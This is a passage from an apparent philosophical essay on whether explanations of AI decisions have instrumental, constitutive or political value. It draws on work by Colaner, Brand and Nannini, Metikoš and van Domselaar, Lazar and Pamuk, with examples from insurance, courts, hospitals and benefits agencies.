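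The proposal can reduce accuracy. Suppose the insurer's model sends 300 of 1,000 claims to employees, who judge 80% of them correctly, while the model alone would have judged 90% of them correctly. The employees then make 60 mistakes where the model would have made 30, and some of the extra mistakes will be rejections of valid claims. Buijsman can reply that employees who saw the model's verdicts might not do much better than 80%, given how badly people use such advice. That does not answer the objection if the insurer could let the model decide alone. The insurer also has to pay employees to assess 300 claims from scratch, and the employees have to keep the skills to do it.

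A less obvious problem is that some of the unfairness may move to a step that nobody explains. Suppose customers in each of two districts submit 100 invalid claims. The model sends 40 claims from the first district and 80 from the second to employees, who correctly reject them all, and the insurer pays the rest automatically. Every rejection has a good explanation, yet people in the second district are twice as likely to have an invalid claim rejected. Only an explanation of the model, or a comparison of the two districts, would reveal why. The regular checks on automatic payments might catch this if the insurer sorted the results by district.

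The screening example raises a similar question about which decision needs an explanation. A woman whom only the AI system flagged can get a full explanation of her eventual diagnosis, but not of why she had to come back. That may be acceptable when the next step is another scan, but it is harder to accept when the next step is an invasive biopsy. Hospitals would therefore have to decide which steps are serious enough that a person must be able to explain them.

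Generative AI also makes it easy to meet the proposal in name only. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) warns that such systems can produce both a recommendation and the reasons for it, ready for an overworked official to approve. It also discusses whether officials have a non-delegable duty to think. An insurance employee who signs a chatbot's rejection letter can read out the reasons in it, but those reasons played no part in what the employee did. Buijsman's proposal requires the reasons to be the employee's own. The insurer could make this more likely by having employees record their decision and main reasons before any software drafts the letter, though this would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

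## Explanation as respect and as a condition of legitimate power

A customer may feel insulted to learn that an insurance employee signed a chatbot's rejection letter without thinking about the claim, even if the rejection was correct. Some philosophers believe that people owe each other explanations as a form of respect, whether or not the explanations change anything. Others argue that governments have no right to use power in ways they cannot explain. If either group is right, explanations have final or constitutive value as well as instrumental value.

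### Whether unexplained decisions dehumanize people

Colaner argues that explanations are intrinsically valuable because unexplainable systems can be dehumanizing. *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?* supports this claim with arguments from participation, knowledge and actualization. Each argument can be developed to show either that explanations are valuable in themselves or that they are valuable only as a means to something else.

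People can't take part in a discussion of a decision if they know nothing about the grounds for it. Someone whose welfare payments stop for no stated reason is in a similar position to a parcel that goes wherever a sorting machine sends it. Suppose this person gets an explanation, argues their case and loses, and the payments still stop. If the agency has nevertheless treated them better than it would have by refusing to discuss the matter, participation is valuable for its own sake, and the explanation has constitutive value as part of it. Many people would accept this, although it is hard to set aside the thought that people who can argue their case sometimes win.

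The argument from knowledge can start from the fact that people try to make sense of what happens to them. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, discuss "hermeneutic harm", which people suffer when they cannot understand or come to terms with an unwelcome event. An opaque system can cause this harm even if it makes no mistakes. But the harm is psychological, so an explanation that prevents it has instrumental value, and a convincing false explanation might prevent it just as well. To avoid this result, a defender of the argument has to claim that knowing the truth is good for people in itself. That claim is more plausible for the cause of a husband's death than for how a bank's credit model works.

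Actualization means developing and using one's abilities. A warehouse worker who follows unexplained instructions from scheduling software all day gets little practice in planning or judgement. Explanations might help, but so might training or a more varied job. On this reading, an explanation has only instrumental value, as a means to the worker's development, which has final value.

Of the three, participation therefore gives the best support for Colaner's conclusion. It also suggests a limit to that conclusion. A laboratory machine that reports a patient's blood sugar without an explanation does not dehumanize anyone, because the patient can still discuss with a doctor what to do about the result.

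### Duties between people who could change places

Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, start from the duties of the person who uses an AI system. They borrow an example from Korsgaard. Someone can use French law to tell another person what to do only if that person is subject to it, and in doing so they accept that the law binds them too. Brand and Nannini think moral duties work similarly. A business owner who demands that a bank judge a loan application on its merits must accept that they would owe applicants the same if they worked at the bank. Their argument can be set out as follows:

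1. Moral duties hold between beings who could change places and who share their reasons with each other.
2. An AI system cannot change places with a loan applicant, because it does not justify what it does by moral norms and has none of a human being's vulnerability.
3. The duty to the applicant therefore belongs to the bank employee who uses the system.
4. An employee who approves an opaque recommendation has no reason to share except that the system made it.

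*Conclusion:* Explanations have moral value because they help employees fulfil their duties to applicants.

Premise 1 is too strong as an account of all duties, since adults have duties to babies and animals, who cannot change places with them. Brand and Nannini set such cases aside because, they argue, AI systems take over the work of fully rational adults. This explains why people expect reciprocity from a bank, but it doesn't show that every duty depends on reciprocity.

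Premise 4 is also questionable, because a system's good record can itself be a reason to follow it. Brand and Nannini would answer that an employee who relies on that record is acting as the system's instrument. But a nurse who gives the dose a doctor prescribed is not merely the doctor's instrument, as long as the nurse has good reason to trust the doctor and would object to an obvious mistake.

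Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that explanations have final value. Brand and Nannini describe their moral value as instrumental. An employee who had studied the application and decided independently could also give reasons for the decision without any explanation of the model.

### Dignity and voice in court

Legal theorists have long debated whether fair procedures matter apart from the verdicts they produce. Metikoš and van Domselaar apply this debate to courts, some of which already use AI. In Sweden, a system called OxRec predicts whether inmates will reoffend, and a Dutch court has tested a language model that helps judges write criminal verdicts.

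On *dignitarian* theories, a fair procedure respects people as rational agents. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that a court must inform and consult a person about the facts and the law, because it should not treat them as a thing to be decided upon. *Relational* theories are based instead on people's dependence on each other. How a court treats someone affects their sense of self-worth, so judges should be impartial, trustworthy and respectful, and should offer "voice", which means listening attentively to what people have to say "even when there is no chance of influencing the outcome".

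Dignitarian and relational theories both value procedures apart from verdicts, but a procedure can look respectful without being so. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that either theory, taken alone, might allow an unfaithful explanation. A dignitarian could say that people in court debate the reasons a judge states, not the hidden causes of the judge's opinion, so a plausible account of the AI system gives them enough to debate. On a relational theory, people may trust an authority that seems to care about them even if it is not entirely honest. A system that profiled defendants by ethnicity could then come with a friendly, readable explanation that never mentioned ethnicity. Critics call this concern with form "procedural fetishism". Metikoš and van Domselaar conclude that explanations should be faithful and that courts should help people use them, even if this sometimes means choosing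 a less accurate system.

Dignitarians could reach part of this conclusion from their own premises. If a judge relies on a risk score and the defendant receives a false account of what produced it, the defendant can only argue about something that did not affect the case, and so takes no part in the discussion that mattered. The value of participation therefore gives courts a reason to be truthful even when the truth would not change the verdict.

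### What people say they want explanations for

People who receive AI decisions may not share philosophers' views about respect. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes five three-hour workshops that researchers from Google and the market research firm Ipsos held in late 2019 with a total of 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants considered how organisations might use AI to diagnose strokes, screen job applicants, score credit or help enforce the law. For each use they saw, they chose among three systems, which differed mainly in accuracy and in whether people could get an explanation, appeal or rely on outside oversight.

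Most of the reasons they gave for wanting explanations were instrumental. They wanted to challenge mistakes, find out how to improve their chances next time, and let others check for discrimination. Some hoped that doctors would learn from a system's diagnoses. A few described explanations as a sign of good will or respect, and some simply described themselves as people who need explanations. One American said "I'm 100% okay with whatever result it is" but still wanted to hear how the system got there, which sounds like wanting an explanation for its own sake. Yet the same participant later chose the most accurate system over one that explained itself, reasoning that the explanation would probably be too hard to follow and that an appeal was still possible.

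Some participants also saw no need for an explanation when a clear photograph showed a car in a no-parking zone, or when they would not ask a human for one. Others said an explanation might come at a bad time. Woodruff and colleagues did not count how many people held each view, so their study shows the range of reasons but not how common each is.

British researchers have asked citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear from experts for several days before deciding, to choose between accuracy and explanation. Woodruff and colleagues report that these jurors put accuracy ahead of explanations in healthcare, but not in the non-medical situations they considered. This suggests that people do not think respect always requires an explanation, since patients deserve as much respect as job applicants. One likely reason is that patients and doctors want the same thing, whereas an applicant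 may need to argue with an employer. Fear of error also affected people's choices in the 2019 workshops. Several participants worried about being among the 5% for whom a system was wrong, and one compared it to playing poker.

To isolate the value of respect, researchers would have to offer people two procedures with the same decisions, error rates and rights of appeal, and include explanations in only one. Studies of perceived fairness come closer to this than the juries did. Metikoš and van Domselaar cite a long line of research by Allan Lind, Tom Tyler and others that found people care about fair procedures independently of the results. One influential interpretation is that the way authorities treat people shows them how much they count as members of the group. A 2023 study by Yurrita and colleagues found that people also regard algorithmic decisions as fairer when they can get an explanation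 and contest the outcome.

These findings support the view that people value explanations partly as signs of respect. They don't prove that explanations have this value regardless of what people think, but what counts as disrespect depends partly on shared expectations. Refusing to shake hands is an insult only where people expect a handshake. If nearly everyone came to see unexplained credit scores as normal, a bank that gave no explanation would insult its customers less, though it might wrong them in other ways.

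### Whose respect an automatic explanation expresses

A hospital can show a patient respect by having a doctor take ten minutes to explain a decision, partly because the doctor could have spent that time on something else. Software can write the same explanation in a second. In Brazil, INACIA uses a language model to assess whether legal cases have merit and to write specific reasons for each assessment. If respect is an attitude one person has towards another, those reasons can express the software's respect only if the software has such attitudes. They may not express the respect of the people who run it either, since those people may never have heard of the case.

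Automated explanations could still express the institution's respect. A wheelchair ramp at a town hall shows respect for people who use wheelchairs because the town decided to build it and keeps it clear, even though nobody thinks about each visitor who uses it. Similarly, a bank could show respect by paying for software that gives each applicant a true and usable explanation, and by having staff who will answer when an applicant disagrees.

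The comparison also shows when an automatic explanation would fail to express respect. A letter that invites questions nobody will answer is an empty gesture, like a ramp that leads to a locked door. A bank that used software to find the wording that drew the fewest complaints would be manipulating its customers. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues warn that language models make such manipulation easier for both people and machines. Readers might be unable to tell a manipulative letter from a sincere one, and might even prefer the manipulative one, so researchers cannot determine whether an institution respects people by surveying how respected they feel.

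Some decisions seem to call for more than institutional respect. A family whose relative dies after a hospital refuses treatment may want to hear the reasons from someone who knew the case, and would find even an excellent automated letter cold. A person who explains the decision can also be sorry and listen. The value lies mainly in the conversation, and the explanation is one part of it.

In the equal outcomes case, the hospital that explains its recommendations may treat its patients with more respect. The difference depends on how the other hospital responds when patients ask for explanations. If it answers willingly but doesn't send explanations to patients who have no interest in them, there may be no difference. If it refuses to answer because it considers their questions a nuisance, it treats them badly even though their health is just as good. Respect therefore gives stronger support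 to a duty to answer people who ask than to a duty to explain every decision.

A hospital that sends a patient an explanation has shown respect even if the patient never reads it, just as someone who sends a sincere letter of apology has apologised even if the letter is never opened. But an explanation that software files where nobody can reach it expresses nothing to anyone. A hospital that sincerely gives patients an incorrect explanation may still have respected them fully, although they don't understand the decision.

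### Lazar's argument from legitimate power

The respect owed to a patient concerns one person at a time, but Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that people who hold power owe explanations mainly to the political community. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. AI can concentrate this kind of power. In the past, only legislatures and higher courts could change bail decisions across many American jurisdictions. Now the head of the company behind COMPAS, the secret formula that some courts use, could do so by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

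The argument has three premises:

1. When people govern others and the stakes are high, good aims are normally not enough. They must also use their power in the right way and have the right to use it.
2. They meet these two conditions only if members of the political community are able to find out whether they do.
3. Members of the community can find this out only if those in power are able to explain their decisions.

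*Conclusion:* People who govern others by means of AI must normally be able to explain the decisions they make with it.

Procedural legitimacy, Lazar's term for using power in the right way, includes staying within fixed limits, following rules people know in advance, treating like cases alike, and letting people challenge decisions. Proper authority, the right to use power, comes from democratic authorisation. Lazar allows that an important enough goal can sometimes justify acting without either.

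To defend premise 2, Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 residents at random as litter constables. The town tells only the people picked and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. Nobody can tell this constable from an impostor, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

A critic could say that the constables have authority but cannot prove it, just as someone whose birth certificate burned in a fire is still a citizen. Publicity would then be evidence of authority, not part of it. But a constable's authority, unlike citizenship, is supposed to give people a reason to obey, and an order that nobody can tell from an impostor's does not give them one.

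Lazar also argues that people are not being treated as equals if they cannot tell whether those in power are treating them that way. This seems too strong. An examiner who marks every paper fairly in private treats the candidates equally, even if they cannot check. But the candidates depend entirely on the examiner's good will. If they could see how the examiner marked, they could object and perhaps have the examiner replaced, which would give them some power over the examiner. Publicity is plausibly part of standing as an equal to those in power, even if they can treat people equally without it.

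Someone who judges government only by its results will reject this step, and will probably also value democracy only as a way to get good policies. Lazar replies that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. The argument therefore depends on the view that self-government and equal standing are valuable in themselves.

If that view is correct, explanations have constitutive value, meaning that making them available is part of legitimate government, as a hearing is part of a fair trial. Citizens need to be able to learn how officials make decisions and on whose authority, and information about how officials decide is an explanation of the decision system. The political theorist Thomas Christiano similarly argues that a just society must treat its members as equals and also let them see that it does so, because people disagree about justice, make mistakes and tend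 to favour their own interests. A just decision is defective if it is not public, although publicity does not make an unjust decision better. The value of publicity therefore depends on human limits, and would be much smaller in a community whose members always agreed and never made mistakes.

### What citizens need to be able to find out

Lazar's argument does not require an explanation of every decision. Those in power must be able to give one if the community asks, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow, and it may often be enough to explain a whole system. When secrecy is necessary, as in military operations, they can explain their decisions to elected representatives in private. Lazar describes several things that citizens or their representatives would have to find out, and many of these do not require looking inside the model:

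| What citizens need to know | What would show it | Does it require an explanation of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the decision, and on whose authority | A record that leads back to an elected body | No |
| What rule the agency applied | A published rule and the reasons for it | Only if the model learned the rule from data |
| Whether the developers used suitable data | A description of the training data | No |
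| Whether the agency treats like cases alike | Tests that change one irrelevant fact, such as race | Yes, but testers can get it without looking inside |
| Whether decisions rest on relevant facts | Information about what drives the outputs | Yes |

Christiano's principle may require more than this. A driver fined for speeding can expect the police to say how fast the car was going. The police could not justify the fine by saying that drivers of that type of car tend to speed, even if the statistics were accurate. A model that predicts reoffending gives a court something closer to this statistical reason, because it scores prisoners by their similarity to people who reoffended and got caught. If people need reasons that connect the law with the facts of their own case to see that they are treated as equals, a description of the whole system will not provide them.

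Lazar offers another argument for knowing officials' reasons, based on self-determination. Someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices knowing why they are right. Lazar thinks the same is true of a community whose officials rely on models that nobody understands. As with the oracle that answers scientists' questions, the argument is stronger for a community's goals than for its methods. Voters who had chosen to reduce hospital waiting times would lose little control if an opaque but well-tested model drew up the schedules, but they would lose more if it decided which patients mattered most.

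For similar reasons, Lazar's argument has less force against the biopsy model than against a system that cuts people's benefits. Lazar accepts that patients may reasonably choose an unexplained treatment that works better, since researchers can test it in trials and patients have good reason to trust doctors whose interests match their own. These conditions often don't hold when an agency predicts how people will behave. A patient can also refuse a biopsy. If a public hospital used the model to ration biopsies, it would be exercising power over its patients, and the community would have a stronger claim to know how it was doing so.

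Lazar thinks that private companies that govern on the public's behalf, such as platforms that enforce copyright law by removing posts, must meet much the same standards as the state, but that companies that merely operate with the public's permission owe less. An ordinary lender is probably in the second group, so the argument from legitimacy gives its customers a weaker claim to an explanation than Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy does.

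### Dependence on experts

A government may publish everything about a model and still leave most citizens no better able to judge it. Pamuk argues that citizens then depend on specialists who can select and simplify the information, and who often work for the companies that built the system. Those specialists gain power over officials as well as the public. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about its child protection model, publishing data and methods and inviting outside evaluations. The model's designers reported that it reduced racial bias, while other researchers found racial disparities that staff had reduced by distrusting its recommendations. The experts did not resolve their disagreement, and Pamuk argues that county officials never justified their choices in a forum that would have reached the families most affected.

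Pamuk wants officials to give "system-level justifications", explaining why the government set up the system, what the developers designed it to optimise, and how it redistributes benefits and burdens. Citizens could then judge the system by standards they had set politically. Pamuk's example is the algorithm that the British government used to assign grades after it cancelled school-leaving exams during the pandemic. The algorithm based grades partly on each school's past results. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Public anger led the head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department to resign.

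Pamuk uses the case against Lazar, because ministers had authorised the algorithm and it followed clear rules without discriminating on any legally protected ground. This is a fair criticism of any view that treats correct procedure as enough, but Lazar also requires that power serve justified ends, and people who thought the grades favoured private schools were disputing that it did. The case also shows how much justifying the whole system can depend on explaining the algorithm. People could object to the use of a school's past results because they knew it had lowered students' grades. If a neural network had assigned the grades, comparing schools would have revealed the pattern but perhaps not its cause.

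Lazar's argument can still hold if citizens have to rely on experts. Few citizens can check a government's accounts, but publishing them lets opposition parties, journalists and auditors do so, and these rivals have reasons to expose each other's mistakes. Relying on experts is a more serious problem when they all work for the same supplier or no independent expert has access.

In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups. Within about six weeks, news outlets reported 1,400 cancelled visas. According to Pamuk, students did not see the evidence, and the government did not say how it was using AI. Letting experts inspect the model would have helped, but the public also needed to know how officials defined support for terrorism and how many innocent students they were willing to expel to catch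 one real supporter.

### Publishing goals and error rates instead

If citizens mostly need information about a system's purpose and performance, a government might not need to explain the model. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) propose something close to this in *Transparency as design publicity*. An institution would publish an algorithm's goals and evidence of how well it achieves them. They point out that naming the feature behind a decision does not show that using it was justified. Buijsman also proposed simpler forms of transparency in 2024, but now describes such measures as workarounds.

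Performance figures can conceal an abuse of power. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to select 1,000 of 10,000 claims for investigation. The agency announces that its goal is to find fraud and that 600 of the 1,000 claims were fraudulent. The agency doesn't know that the model bases its selections partly on evidence that a claimant has signed a petition against the agency.

| Claimants | Number | Investigated | Fraud found | Investigated without cause |
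|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | 200 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Did not sign | 9,800 | 900 | 590 | 310 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

The agency investigates half of the people who signed the petition but only about 9% of those who did not. The published success rate of 60% does not reveal this, and rates for men and women or for different age groups might look normal. Publishing the list of inputs would reveal the problem if the petition were on it, but not if the model inferred people's opinions from their letters. Citizens could learn that the agency was, in effect, punishing its critics only if somebody found out what the model was responding to.

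Loi and colleagues could reply that independent inspectors should test the model by changing one detail of a claim at a time. This would be an improvement, and inspectors could do it without understanding the network. But if they found that criticism of the agency made an investigation more likely, they would have learned part of why the model selects some claims and not others, which is an explanation in the ordinary sense. Publishing goals and error rates can therefore replace explanations of individual outputs in many low-stakes systems, but it is a poor substitute when officials could use a system to punish opponents or favour friends.

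Suppose two benefits agencies make the same correct decisions, but only one can explain how it makes them. Claimants are no worse off at the agency that can't. On Lazar's view the community still has a complaint against that agency, because citizens can't tell whether it uses its power properly and have to trust that it does. Sceptics can object that citizens who knew that every decision was correct would have no complaint, but these citizens don't know that, and if they had a way to find out, the agency would already be meeting part of Lazar's requirement.

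An explanation that nobody reads can still contribute to legitimacy, as public accounts can in a year when nobody opens them. Citizens or their representatives could have read it, so officials had to answer to them. If the agency withholds the explanation from everyone, including auditors and elected representatives, the explanation contributes nothing to legitimacy.
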